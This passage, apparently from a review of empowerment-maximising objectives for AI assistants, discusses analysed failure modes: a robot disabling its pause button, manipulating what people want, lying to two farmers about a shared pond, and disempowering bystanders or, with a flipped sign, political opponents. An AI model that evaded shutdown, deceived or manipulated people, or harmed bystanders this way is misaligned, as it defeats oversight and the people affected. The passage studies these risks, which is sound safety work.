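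A reliable robot might break down far less often than once in 100 steps, so it would have to plan with a failure rate its designers know is too high. In the example, the person would go without three achievable goals for as long as the robot keeps working. That loss may be reasonable in exchange for protection against a breakdown, but the assumed failure rate determines how much protection they get.

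Dependence also makes the pause button less secure. The robot that does everything multiplies the number of goals the person can achieve by five, so it would disable the button if it expected a pause on more than about 25% of steps. The robot that teaches has no such reason to disable the button, because the person can manage just as well without the robot.

A second hedge covers worse failures. The robot assumes a small chance that it will become corrupted and start to minimise human power, and it counts any power people would have after that as negative. This would give it a reason to avoid plans that would be dangerous if it became corrupted. Nobody has yet tested either hedge.

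Without such hedges, the robot may also become more powerful than the people it helps. Heitzig and Potham give the example of a robot that does research and shares its findings, some of which only the robot can understand. They consider it debatable whether this is a problem if people gain power too. But the findings could make the robot harder to control, and the objective has no term for the robot's own power.

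### Influence on wants and beliefs

An assistant can change what a person wants without changing what they can do. Suppose it persuades someone who loves visiting friends to stay at home and decorate. The friends are still there and the hallway is still clear, so every goal is as achievable as before. Fixing the weights removes the reward for this persuasion, as in the example of the paint catalogues, but gives the assistant no reason to avoid it. The person might object strongly if they learned what had happened.

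Measures based on a person's actual behaviour can reward persuasion. If adopting a child would lower the couple's later effective empowerment, an assistant that maximises that measure could gain by making them lose interest in children, without needing to hide the agency's letter.

False beliefs can increase what people are able to achieve. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their robot might mislead people about one another when accurate beliefs would make their goals less achievable. For example, two farmers might share a pond that will last the summer only if both use less water, and each will cut back only if they expect the other to. The robot could falsely tell each farmer that the other has already agreed to cut back. Both would then do so, the pond would last and both farmers would have more power.

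To discourage this, Heitzig and Potham suggest a penalty for any difference between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the robot's model predicts. The penalty would also give the robot a reason to share its predictions. But it might not stop the lie about the pond. Once both farmers believe the robot, each expects the other to cut back, and each does, so their expectations are correct and the penalty is zero. The penalty also doesn't cover false beliefs about other things, such as the risks of an operation.

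### Adding up over several people

Every calculation so far has scored one person at a time, but most actions affect several people. Heitzig and Potham combine the individual power $I_h$ of each person $h$ into the total

$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h},$$

where a larger $\xi$ gives more protection to people with little power. They derive this form from axioms like those for a single person. Among other things, the axioms require that everyone count equally and that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one raise the total.

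With $\xi = 1$, each person contributes 1 divided by their effective number of goals, and a smaller sum is better. If two people each have 1 bit of power, or two goals, each contributes 0.5 and the sum is 1. If one of them falls to 0 bits, their contribution rises to 1. The other person's contribution stays above zero however many goals they gain, so the sum is still greater than 1, and no gain to the second person can make up for the first person's loss.

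This protection depends on how many other people gain. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to $k$ others who start with 1 bit (two goals) each can compensate for the loss of someone's last choice if $k \leq 2^{\xi} - 1$. With $\xi = 1$, that covers only one other person. If two others gain, taking away someone's last choice raises the total if both end up with more than four goals. With 100 others, the total rises even if each goes only from 2 goals to 2.03, an increase of less than 2%.

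Heitzig and Potham motivate their strong aversion to inequality with the idea of minimal individual rights, but people don't usually think a right disappears because enough others would benefit slightly from violating it. For one person's last choice to outweigh gains to a million others who have 1 bit each, $\xi$ would have to be about 20. At that value, the robot would give almost no weight to anyone except the people with the least power.

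The rule with $\xi = 1$ is less strict for people with many options. According to the 2025 version, when $k$ is large, giving two more options to a person who has $k$, or five more to a person who has $2k$, can make up for taking one from someone else who has $k$. Heitzig and Potham also expect the robot to split resources equally between two people if each person's power, in bits, rises in proportion to what they receive.

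### Harm to people the assistant doesn't serve

Many assistants have objectives that include only the one user they work for. In Yang and colleagues' random grids, such assistants disempowered a bystander in 27% to 96% of cases. These figures are for effective empowerment, not a sum over goals. The simulated people always planned the shortest path to their current goal and got a new random goal whenever they reached one.

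Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's effective empowerment over the whole episode, but at each point they estimate it only three steps ahead, so they would miss the loss of anything further away than that. The simulated bystander also can't learn to avoid the assistant or complain to its owner, as a real person might.

A theorem in the same paper gives a condition for this harm. If an assistant chooses actions that help the user at the bystander's expense so often that the bystander's losses outweigh any gains from the assistant's other actions, the bystander ends up with less empowerment. The theorem explains why the assistant's objective matters as well as the layout of the grid, but it doesn't predict how often an assistant will choose harmful actions.

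Assistants that maximised the user's empowerment did less harm when they could move any box from anywhere than when they could only push and pull the boxes next to them. Yang and colleagues suspect that being able to move any box gave assistants more ways to help the user without getting in the bystander's way. In one grid, an assistant with a body moved boxes to form a narrow passage and then stood in it until the user came towards it, although this behaviour varied a good deal between training runs. Whether an assistant maximised empowerment or inferred the user's goal made a statistically clear difference only when it could move any box.

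If the objective includes the bystander, someone has to decide how much weight the bystander gets. Yang and colleagues weighted the user and the bystander equally in their joint objective, but they point out that the method doesn't determine what the weights should be, and that the assistant would need to know which actions each bystander can take. Because the objective adds the two people's bits together, an assistant maximising it would take away a bystander's only bit if that gave the user two more. If both began with 1 bit, Heitzig and Potham's rule with $\xi = 1$ would forbid this.

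A designer could also leave people out on purpose. Myers and colleagues warn that anyone using their method must choose whose empowerment to maximise, and that reversing one sign makes the assistant minimise it. They imagine someone using such an assistant to handicap political opponents.
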